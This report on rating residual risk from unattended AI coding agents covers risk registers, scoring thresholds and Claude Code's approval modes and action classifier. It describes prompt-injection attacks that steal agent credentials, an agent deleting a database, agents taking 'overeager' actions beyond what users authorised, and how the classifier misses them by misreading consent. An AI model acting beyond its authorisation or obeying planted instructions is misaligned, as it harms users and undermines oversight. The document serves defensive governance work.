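# Residual risk from unattended AI agents and the governance review of their tool use

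## What residual risk is and what makes an agent run unattended

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. A factory that guards its machines and trains its operators will still have some accidents, and its managers have to decide whether they can accept that. Organisations face the same decision with AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. Organisations increasingly let these agents run unattended, meaning that nobody reviews their actions before they take effect. They can limit an agent's permissions, isolate it from important systems and check its actions automatically before they run, but some chance of harm will remain. Someone has to estimate that risk, decide whether to accept it, and reassess it when the model, tools or permissions change.

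A hypothetical software company starts an agent at two o'clock every night to maintain its code. The agent finds and updates outdated software libraries, runs the tests, repairs what broke and leaves its proposed changes for the engineers to read in the morning. It takes about 200 separate actions a night. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

### Risk, controls and what remains

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes guidelines on risk management as ISO 31000 and a list of terms as ISO 31073, the successor to ISO Guide 73. India adopted the list unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good surprises as well as bad ones. Its definition of the level of a risk, a combination of an event's consequences and their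 likelihood, is closer to what an agent's owner needs. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) similarly treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which reached version 1.5 in May 2026.

Risk in this sense combines how likely a harmful event is with how severe it would be. The nightly agent will probably break a test eventually, but that hardly matters. It is much less likely to delete the customer database, but doing so could put the company out of business. A rating based on likelihood alone would wrongly rank the broken test above the deletion.

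A control is any measure that makes a harmful event less likely, less severe or quicker to detect. For the nightly agent, a credential that cannot open the customer database makes a deletion less likely, a backup makes it less severe, and an alert on mass deletions helps somebody notice sooner. In defining controls, ISO cautions that they do not always have the effect people intend or assume.

Risk before controls is the likelihood and severity of harm if no control worked. Risk managers also call it inherent risk, although the ISO list doesn't include that term. This risk is hypothetical because no sensible company would run the agent without working controls. Estimating it still helps the company see how much it depends on its controls and how much harm the agent could do overnight if one of them failed.

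ISO defines residual risk as the risk "remaining after risk treatment". Treatment is a slightly wider term than control, because it also includes buying insurance or dropping the activity. ISO notes that residual risk can contain unidentified risk, which makes it hard to rate. Even if a company lists every way it can think of in which the agent might do harm, and estimates each one, the residual risk will still include whatever is missing from the list. IMDA makes a similar point about agents, saying that "there will always be a level of risk remaining" even after an organisation has chosen a suitable use and set limits on the agent, especially while the technology is changing so quickly. IMDA leaves the organisation to decide whether that level is tolerable.

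Risk tolerance is the level of residual risk that an organisation has decided in advance it will accept. This timing matters because a team that has already built an agent and watched it save work has a reason to accept whatever risk remains. ISO describes risk acceptance as an informed decision to take a particular risk, and it keeps accepted risks subject to monitoring and review. The organisation records these decisions in a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner, controls, ratings and next review date. One entry for the nightly agent might cover deleting data outside the code repository. It would name the head of engineering as owner, list the restricted credential and the isolated machine as controls, give the risk's rating before and after those controls, and set a review in three months.

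### Agents, tools and tool calls

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. IMDA looks for some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal a user has set. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more simply, as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. A tool is anything the agent can call to read or change the world outside the model. Common tools include a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database, a browser and a payment service. An agent can also call another agent as a tool.

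The language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as the shell and a command to delete a folder. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to write its next request. A run consists of a long chain of these tool calls.

Approval, whether by a person or a program, has to happen in the short gap between the model's request for a tool call and the call's execution. Permissions and isolation apply later, when they determine what the running call can reach. An organisation can combine approval with these controls, and a weakness in one makes the other more important.

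### Degrees of supervision

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers most of the possible approval arrangements in one product. Manual mode is at the strict end, with a person approving the agent's actions one at a time. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in this mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but does simple reading inside the working folder without asking.

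In the next arrangement, the person is replaced by an action classifier, a model that allows or blocks proposed tool calls. Claude Code first applies the user's written rules, then allows reading and ordinary edits in the working folder, and sends most of the remaining calls to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data to outside addresses.

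The loosest arrangement requires no approval. In Claude Code, this is the bypassPermissions mode, which turns off the prompts and the classifier. Tool calls then run immediately, with a few exceptions, such as a command to delete the user's entire home directory. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to keep this mode for isolated environments without internet access and warns that it gives no protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads.

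In the remaining case, scheduled and headless runs, a timer or another program starts the agent, and there is no screen where a person could answer a question. Running an agent this way does not determine which approval rule applies, so the organisation still has to choose one of the rules above, and each behaves differently when there is nobody to ask.

| Approval rule in Claude Code | With a person at the keyboard | In a headless run |
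|---|---|---|
| A person approves | The agent waits for an answer | Claude Code denies any call that needs approval, unless someone has allowed it in advance |
| An action classifier approves | After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the person | After the same number of blocks, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working |
| Nobody approves | Calls run at once, and the person can interrupt | Calls run at once, and nobody is there to interrupt |

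A headless run can thus be the most restricted arrangement or the least. Claude Code starts headless runs in Manual mode unless the user chooses otherwise, which in effect limits the agent to harmless actions and those on a preapproved list. The nightly maintenance agent would get little done in that mode, because repairing code requires commands that nobody could have listed beforehand, so the invented company has given it an action classifier instead.

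An agent runs unattended when no person sees or approves its actions before they take effect, even if someone reads the log the next morning. On IMDA's four-step scale of human involvement, this is the level "agent operates, human observes", in which the agent needs no approval while it works and people may audit its actions afterwards.

### What changes when nobody is watching

Errors can grow larger when no one checks each step. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents a stock figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little. A person approving each order might have stopped at the first odd number. Even without such knock-on effects, a longer run is more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose that each action of the nightly agent has an independent 0.5% chance of containing a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 10% over 20 actions and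 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 200. These figures are illustrative and leave out that later steps can make an early mistake worse and that the agent can catch some mistakes itself, for example when a test fails.

People also find the harm later. If the nightly agent sends a password to a public website at ten past two, the password is exposed until the engineers arrive, and for longer if they read only the finished code and skip the log. How much harm a delay does depends on the action. Dayos, an automation company among IMDA's case studies, lets an agent resolve its simplest IT requests, such as password resets, with no engineer involved. The employee who made the request confirms the proposed fix, and a reviewer audits a sample of the actions every two weeks. An error could therefore go unnoticed for two weeks, or longer if the sample misses it. Dayos accepts this because it limits the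 arrangement to actions it can fully reverse. IMDA advises organisations against leaving OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that came with few security controls, unsupervised for extended periods.

The other difficulty is the number of actions, which is partly why organisations stop watching. At half a minute per action, an engineer would need 100 minutes to read one night's work by the maintenance agent, and a company with ten such agents would need more than two full-time readers. In interactive sessions, too, permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and people who face that many prompts do not read them all carefully. In its earlier study of autonomy, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks that customers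 ran through its programming interface, against 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests that this may be because step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the steps multiply, or because complex tasks come more often from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom anyway.

### Unattended and autonomous are different things

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent decides how to reach a goal. IMDA counts both the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement towards it, but separating the two makes risk easier to judge. For example, an agent that follows a fixed procedure every night has little autonomy, even though it runs wholly unattended. An agent that plans a difficult repair itself has a great deal of autonomy, even if an engineer attends throughout and approves each command.

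Running unattended does not by itself make an agent dangerous. When Anthropic had Claude score tool calls from 1 to 10, routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. The danger also depends a good deal on what the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions.

Turning off approval also doesn't necessarily leave an agent unattended. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Many of them had evidently switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it worked. Live monitoring is a borderline case, because a person watching the screen may stop a bad plan halfway but will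 rarely be fast enough to stop a single command. It is still much better than no monitoring, and a rating should distinguish between the two.

### How common the practice is

The best available figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own product, Claude Code. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. For most of them, the rule covered a general-purpose programming language, which in practice permits almost anything.

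These sessions can't all be counted as unattended, because they are interactive, and the person who started each one at a keyboard may have stayed there. Most of the agent's turns are also short. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. The 62% includes anyone who had ever removed the prompts, however briefly. But the figures leave out headless runs, the clearest cases of unattended work. They therefore show that people readily give up approval, but do not measure what share of agent work goes unwatched. Anthropic published the figures to support making the action classifier the default, a change it began in August, and the shares may have moved since.

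Some agents do run fully unattended. Nuro, a customer Anthropic describes, runs research agents overnight under the action classifier and has finished code ready for review by morning. People at Nuro review the code after the commands that produced it have already run. The hypothetical maintenance agent works the same way.

### From the first estimate to the next review

An organisation that wants to run such an agent first estimates the risk before controls. It then applies its controls, measures how often they fail and uses both to calculate the residual risk. It rates the residual risk and compares the rating with its risk tolerance. The owner of the risk then accepts or refuses it. A refusal can lead to stronger controls, fewer tools, human supervision or a decision not to use the agent. If the owner accepts the risk, the organisation records it in the register with a date for its governance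 review, a scheduled examination by people who have the authority to change or stop the agent's use. A new model, a new tool or a wider permission can make the estimate wrong before that date, and the organisation then has to rate the risk again without waiting for the review.

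## Rating the risk before any controls

To estimate the risk before controls, an organisation first lists what the agent can reach and what it can do there. The nightly maintenance agent does 40 runs a night, each of about five actions, on the 250 nights a year before a working day. That makes 10,000 runs a year. These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones. Each run handles one library, from looking up its latest version on the web to proposing the change. The agent needs web access, a shell and a credential for the code repository that all the company's engineers share.

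### Listing what the agent can do

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue for starting with a list of an agent's capabilities, meaning the kinds of action it can carry out on its own, rather than a list of its tools. Their paper presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework of GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. A single tool can allow very different actions. A connector to the code-hosting site GitHub, for instance, lets an agent both read other people's proposals and commit its own code. Competing search tools all do much the same thing, so a list of capabilities stays valid when the company swaps one for another. People without technical training can also understand such a list.

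The framework lists 13 agent capabilities, including planning, delegating to other agents, making payments, and running code. The nightly agent has at least six of them: planning, choosing tools, searching the internet, running code, managing files, and using programmatic interfaces, including to push code to a remote repository.

The team then asks how each capability could cause harm. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a guide to the framework, suggests imagining the worst scenario if the capability malfunctioned or somebody misused it. For attacks, IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the team maps every route that untrusted data can take through the system. In the nightly agent, text from a library's web page reaches the model, the model writes a shell command, and the command runs on a machine that holds the repository credential. An attacker who controls the web page therefore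 has a route to the credential that consists entirely of steps in the agent's normal work.

Conventional risk management requires a full list of a system's activities before anyone approves it, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this approach fails for agents with a broad remit. Many never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they cannot characterise. The usual response is to restrict the agent to actions that someone can list, which rules out the more open-ended uses. The nightly agent has a narrow purpose, but its shell can run almost any command, so "running code" on its list covers both the tests and a command that wipes the machine.

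### What makes a harm severe or likely

IMDA gives five factors that affect the severity of a harm and five that affect its likelihood.

| Factor | What raises the risk | The nightly agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: domain | Little tolerance for error, or critical business processes that depend on the agent | Maintains the company's main product |
| Severity: sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially with memory that lasts between sessions | Can read source code and a credential |
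| Severity: external systems | The agent can leak data to outside services or overload them | Can send data to any website |
| Severity: scope of actions | Writing as well as reading, and a wide range of actions | Writes code and has a shell |
| Severity: reversibility | Changes that nobody can easily undo | Engineers can undo a code change but not a leak |
| Likelihood: autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps | Decides how to repair what broke |
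| Likelihood: task complexity | Many steps, or steps that need careful analysis | Short runs, but some difficult repairs |
| Likelihood: external systems | The agent reads content that outsiders control | Reads public web pages |
| Likelihood: outside suppliers | The organisation has little view of the agent's workings or control over them | Uses another company's model |
| Likelihood: system complexity | Several agents that interact, or feedback loops | One agent working alone |

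External systems count twice in the risk rating because data can move both in and out. An agent that reads the web is easier to attack, and one that can also send data out can do more damage if an attack succeeds.

IMDA does not give these factors weights or a scale, so two teams could agree on every row and still reach different ratings. Dayos, the automation company that lets an agent reset passwords, built its own simple procedure, scoring every type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, such as correcting the links between two systems, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems and to people's permissions. Because Dayos rates each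 type of request separately, the same agent can run unattended on some and not on others.

### From a capability to a scored risk

Khoo and colleagues describe each risk in three parts: an element of the system, a failure mode and a hazard. The element can be a component of the agent (its model, tools, instructions or memory), a feature of the overall design (how agents connect, what they may access, how people monitor them) or one of the 13 capabilities. The failure mode can be the agent itself failing, an outsider manipulating it, or a tool or resource malfunctioning. The hazard is the resulting harm, which the framework divides into nine categories, including data breaches, stolen identities, danger to users and the spread of false information. For instance, an agent that obeys instructions planted on a website combines the internet capability with outside manipulation, and the result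 could fall under any of the nine hazards.

With 20 elements and three failure modes, a team has 60 pairs to consider, and some make no sense. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only the risks supported by academic research or industry cases. This keeps speculation out of the register but also leaves out any harm that nobody has written up yet. Their draft register has 46 risks, each with recommended controls.

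The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact, which is the framework's word for severity, and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* offers sample definitions, which in shortened form are:

| Score | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, major irreversible harm to people, or criminal liability | Almost certain, and regular in similar systems |
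| 4 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm to people | Likely, with cases in comparable systems |
| 3 | Loss of $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm | Possible under specific but achievable conditions |
| 2 | Loss below $10,000 and no harm to people | Unlikely without insider knowledge or a very capable attacker |
| 1 | Minimal consequences | Rare, and dependent on a highly unlikely combination of events |

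GovTech Singapore expects each organisation to adjust these bands, since a bank could absorb a million-dollar loss that would finish a small firm.

Finally, the organisation sets a relevance threshold, which consists of a minimum severity score and a minimum likelihood score. The team must apply controls to every risk that reaches both minimums, and it does not consider the other risks further.

### The research agent and the coding agent

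Khoo and colleagues try the method on two hypothetical agents. One of them, Researcher, takes a question from a user, plans the work, searches the web and compiles a report. They count 38 risks that apply to it. Its company sets the threshold at 3 for severity and 4 for likelihood. Manipulation through malicious websites scores 4 for severity, because the consequences could spread beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. It scores 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done it and need no access to the system. Ten risks pass the threshold, and the team has to adopt or adapt the 17 controls for these risks.

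The coding agent, Vibe Coder, builds simple web applications for people who can't program. It writes and runs the code, then deploys the result to a staging environment, a copy used only for testing. Of 48 applicable risks, 25 meet the minimum scores for severity and likelihood. The result differs from Researcher's partly because Vibe Coder's company is stricter and sets both minimums at 3. Deleting database tables or files scores 3 for severity because no real customers use the staging copy, and 4 for likelihood because the coding platform Replit had already had such a failure.

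These counts illustrate the method and do not measure anything. The count for Vibe Coder is 48 risks, but the published register has 46 in total, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has not been evaluated empirically.

The scores for Researcher also mix the risk before controls with the risk after them. The use of a compromised model scores only 1 for likelihood because Researcher already uses models from trusted providers. Untrusted text in the agent's instructions also scores 1 because the system separates that text from the instructions with special markers. Both measures are on the framework's own list of recommended controls, so the reasoning is circular. The control lowers the score, the low score takes the risk off the list of relevant risks, and the company then has no record of why it needs the control. An engineer who later removed the markers to simplify the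 code would find no warning in that list.

### How a rare catastrophe drops out

Researcher's threshold has a more serious weakness. It requires at least 3 for severity and 4 for likelihood, so a risk that scores 5 for severity and 3 for likelihood drops out. On GovTech Singapore's scales, that could be a loss of several million dollars under specific but achievable conditions, while a likely loss of $10,000 would stay. The team applies the threshold before it looks at controls, so nobody would ask whether something as cheap as a backup could deal with the larger loss. The likelihood scale also doesn't specify a time period or number of runs, although an event that is rare in one run can become likely over 10,000.

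The weakness does not appear in the published example. None of the severity scores printed for Researcher is above 4, and every risk that scores 4 for severity scores at least 4 for likelihood.

A threshold is still worth having because staff time is limited. Khoo and colleagues regard a detailed, customised assessment of every agent as unsustainable in the long run. A company with 50 agents like Researcher would have 1,900 risks to treat without a threshold and 500 with one. People who fill in forms about hundreds of trivial risks will probably also take less care over the important ones. The problem comes only from requiring both minimums in every case.

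A simple fix is to keep every risk with the top severity score, however unlikely it is. Two of GovTech Singapore's three sample thresholds already do this. The one for conservative organisations, such as hospitals and banks, keeps any risk that scores at least 3 for both severity and likelihood, or at least 4 for severity alone. The one for aggressive organisations, such as early start-ups, keeps any risk that scores at least 4 for severity and 3 for likelihood, or 5 for severity alone. The moderate one, for businesses such as online shops, requires at least 3 on both scales and makes no exception. An online shop would therefore drop a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 2, while an early start-up would keep it. GovTech Singapore doesn't explain the difference, which may be an oversight.

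The repair would add little work in the cases that GovTech Singapore has scored. It would add no risks to Researcher's list, even if the company kept everything with a severity of 4. *For AI Developers* also scores an internal fact checker and keeps six of its 35 risks, and the repair would add none there either. However, both agents mostly read and summarise, and an agent that can change code or delete data would probably have more risks at the top of the scale. A team could also avoid the extra work by scoring a catastrophe as 4 instead of 5. Khoo and colleagues recommend that a central governance team validate and audit what developers declare, and severity scores are a good place to start.

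Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the reversibility of its actions and the sensitivity of its data. An agent that scores 3 on any dimension goes in the highest of three tiers, so good scores elsewhere can't offset a serious weakness. But one of the dimensions is autonomy, and operating with no real-time oversight scores 3. Every unattended agent would therefore be in the top tier, including both the nightly agent and one that trades shares. The rule is a sensible way to decide which agents need close attention, but it can't rank unattended agents against each other.

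Dayos avoids the problem differently. It assumes the agent gets a task wrong and rates how bad the result would be, without scoring likelihood.

### Scoring single actions with AURA

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action that an agent proposes. A language model, with some human correction, identifies the contexts that matter, such as an untrusted website, and the relevant dimensions of risk, such as privacy or reversibility. It then gives each combination a score from 0 to 1. The overall score, called gamma, is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100:

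γ = 100 × Σ_d u_d (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d) ÷ Σ_d u_d

Here s_c,d is the score for dimension d in context c, p_c|d is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u_d is the weight of the dimension itself. In the sample score bands, the agent may go ahead with actions that score below 30, applies a safeguard to those between 30 and 60, and refers anything higher to a person. In the worked example, a web agent is about to submit a user's personal details to create an account. The action scores 58, so the agent first confirms the email address and verifies the user's identity.

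An average can hide a catastrophic risk, just as a threshold can. Suppose that an action scores 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.1 on nine other dimensions, all with equal weight. Its gamma is only 19, so the agent would go ahead. Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this and also measure how unevenly the risk is spread, multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by 200 to get a concentration figure between 0 and 100. Here the standard deviation is 0.27 and the concentration is 54, high enough to deserve the targeted review they recommend for outliers. Their sample bands use gamma alone, though, so an organisation would have to add its own limit on concentration.

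AURA is better suited to deciding on individual actions than to filling a risk register. Referring an unattended agent's action to a person also delays it until someone is available. Satta Chiris and Mishra concede that language models alone can't provide reliable or accountable risk evaluation in most contexts.

### Three harms from the nightly agent

To avoid Researcher's circular scores, the invented company first writes down what "before controls" means. It assumes the agent holds an ordinary engineer's credential, which opens the customer database as well as the repository. It also assumes there is no action classifier, no isolation and no backup, and that engineers accept the proposed changes without reading them. The company does better than this on every point, but it will count each improvement later as a control. It then scores the three worst harms it considers plausible.

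The agent could bring a dangerous library into the product. *YUL* (2026) explains that any library version a coding agent declares may be vulnerable or even malicious, which puts the whole project at risk. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 53,277 library changes in 33,596 code proposals by agents and found that agents often chose vulnerable versions when patched ones were available. Of the vulnerable versions that agents introduced, 36.8% needed a major upgrade to reach a safe release, compared with 12.9% of those that people introduced. Major upgrades are the kind most likely to break existing code. The company scores this harm 4 for severity. It scores likelihood 4 rather than 5 because a vulnerable library does no damage until somebody exploits it.

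An attacker could also steal the agent's credential by planting instructions in something the agent reads. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and Shumailov, 2026) demonstrated that such an attack can expose the credentials of agents that maintain code repositories. With an engineer's credential, the attacker could alter the product and copy the customer database, so the severity is 5. Khoo and colleagues gave manipulation through websites a likelihood of 5 for Researcher. The company chooses 4 because the attacker must also get the agent to send the credential out.

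The last harm could happen without an attacker. While trying to fix a failing test, the agent could reset the customer database, mistaking it for a test copy. The company scores the severity 5 because the data is live and has no backup. Vibe Coder's deletion risk scored only 3 for severity because it affected a staging environment. The company scores the likelihood 3 because working on databases is not part of the agent's job and several things would have to go wrong together.

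| Harm (illustrative scores) | Failure mode | Severity | Likelihood | With minimums of 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous library reaches the product | Agent failure or outside manipulation | 4 | 4 | Stays |
| An attacker steals the credential | Outside manipulation | 5 | 4 | Stays |
| The agent deletes the customer database | Agent failure | 5 | 3 | Drops out |

Under Researcher's threshold, the company would drop the only event on the list that could destroy its data without an attacker, and it might never ask why a maintenance agent can open the customer database. It therefore adopts a rule to keep every risk with a severity of 5. It records all three harms in the register, along with the assumptions behind the scores, so that whoever rates the agent next can start from the same point.

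## How much the controls stop and how that is measured

The invented company scored its three worst harms as if the nightly agent had no controls. To find out how much of that risk remains with controls in place, the company has to know what each control does and how often it fails. Some controls make a harmful action impossible, some check whether an action should go ahead, and others limit the damage afterwards.

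### Prevention, judgement and recovery

A hard limit makes an action impossible regardless of the model's output. If the nightly agent's credential opens only the code repository, the agent cannot delete the customer database. Running the agent on a machine with no connection to important systems has a similar effect. A spending cap limits how much money an agent can move. Terminal 3, a data privacy company among IMDA's case studies, uses one for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a maximum for the bank transfer, and secure hardware checks every action against it. The same hardware holds the salaries and account numbers, which the agent never receives and so cannot leak.

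Action classifiers and human approvers assess each action as it comes up, so they can allow a deletion in one situation and stop it in another, but they will sometimes be wrong. Logs, backups and rollback (returning a system to an earlier state) help people discover and repair harm but do not prevent it, and restoring a backup cannot undo the leak of a password.

For the nightly agent, the company could use these controls:

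| Harm | Hard limit | Judgement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous library reaches the product | The agent can install libraries only from an approved source | Engineers review each proposed change | Engineers restore the previous version |
| An attacker steals the credential | The credential opens only the repository and expires every morning | The classifier blocks data going to unknown addresses | The company cancels the credential |
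| The agent deletes the customer database | The credential does not open the database | The classifier blocks mass deletions | The company restores a backup |

IMDA generally prefers hard limits, especially for higher-risk actions, because they follow fixed rules and do not depend on the model's behaviour. An agent instructed not to use a tool might still use it, but it cannot if the organisation blocks access at the tool itself. Central limits also apply equally to all users, whereas written instructions tend to vary from user to user. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends adding more monitoring or human review.

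Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, makes a stricter version of this argument for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls everything the agent does, then examines which protections would still hold. Under that assumption, a classifier lowers the chance of harm but cannot guarantee preventing it, while a withheld permission works as well as before. The argument is about design, and the paper reports no measurements.

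Hard limits are not enough on their own, because nobody can list in advance every command the nightly agent needs for its repairs. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can be the most effective where rules cannot easily define the risk.

Hard limits can also fail, usually because somebody set them up wrongly. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study of the open-source assistant, warns that settings elsewhere in the system may prevent a network restriction from taking effect, and that an ordinary software container may not isolate an agent well enough on its own. IMDA therefore recommends asking the agent to do things it should be unable to do, and checking that it fails. By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so IMDA advises moving the log to permanent storage. It also recommends keeping logging and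 the emergency stop in a separate system that the agent cannot change.

A few attempts at a forbidden action can show whether a hard limit works. A control that relies on judgement needs far more testing, because a classifier or a person may stop an action once and allow a similar one later. Testing measures the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that a control lets through, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Both are necessary, because a control that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero but be useless.

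### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting that uses an action classifier. Anthropic has published detailed results for it, and outside researchers have also tested it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes three tiers of tool calls: safe tools and actions the user has approved in advance, edits inside the project folder, and everything else. Only the last tier, which includes shell commands, web requests and calls to other agents, goes to the classifier. Claude Code ignores the broadest advance approvals, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because developers can review them through version control.

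An organisation can add its own hard limits by writing rules that deny particular actions. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code enforces these rules in every mode and applies them before the classifier evaluates an action.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a model gives a one-word answer on whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the same model reasons about the action step by step and can reverse the decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs on only a small share of them, which reduces the computation needed.

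The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. The classifier therefore cannot check facts that appear only in the results, such as whether a computing job belongs to the user who asked to cancel it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against attacks.

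If a classifier check on Anthropic's servers returns no answer, for example because it timed out, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic's documentation. This is the safer default for an unattended run, where nobody would notice that the check had failed.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. An overeager action, such as using a password the agent happened to find, is meant to serve the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised.

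| | Real calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces the number of actions the classifier wrongly blocks, but it also lets more overeager actions through. If all 200 of the nightly agent's actions went to the classifier, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17 a night, while both stages together would wrongly block fewer than one. The share of overeager actions that get through rises from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both. Anthropic chose this balance for developers who want few interruptions. A company that builds its own classifier for an agent with dangerous permissions could reasonably choose differently.

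The 17% is the most useful of these figures for an agent's owner, since it comes from real mistakes by real agents. It is also the least precise. With 52 actions, 17% is about nine misses, and a slightly different sample could easily have produced five or fourteen. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate, 9/52 or 0.173, n is the 52 actions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.210 ± 0.109) ÷ 1.074, or roughly 9% to 30%. The true miss rate for actions like these could be half the published figure or almost double it. The same calculation gives a much narrower range for the data leaks, about 4% to 7%, but those leaks were artificial.

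The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so it left out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic's engineers may also work differently from people at other companies. The 17% applies only to dangerous actions, which are rare, so it does not mean that 17% of an agent's actions cause harm.

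### Why the classifier misses

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) and the agent overwrote the code's shared history, the classifier would recognise the overwriting as risky but take the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval for later ones. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

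This weakness matters more when an agent runs unattended, because no developer is there to explain what a vague request meant. The nightly agent works all year from one standing instruction to keep the software libraries up to date, which could seem to permit a great deal. The company can help the classifier by stating in that instruction what the agent may not do, and it should set a hard limit for anything that must never happen.

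### Approval fatigue

Human approvers also have a miss rate, which rises with approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without reading them. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's announcement that auto mode would become the default.

Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than commands. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer another solution, so the comparison is weak evidence about safety. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to decide. Very few rejections or very fast decisions may indicate that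 nobody is really reviewing. To measure the miss rate, someone has to show reviewers actions that are known to be dangerous.

To measure how often people block dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

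| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Adding one of these testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

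The artificial setting probably made the testers look worse than developers at work. They had no code or data of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. A person paid to finish a coding task has much less reason to study each prompt than an engineer about to change a live payment system. The study may also have favored the classifier, because the commands were clearly dangerous and had been inserted from outside. Nothing in the session would have looked like permission for them, so the test probably avoided the classifier's main weakness. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, but neither number will apply directly to another workplace.

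### Harm in real sessions

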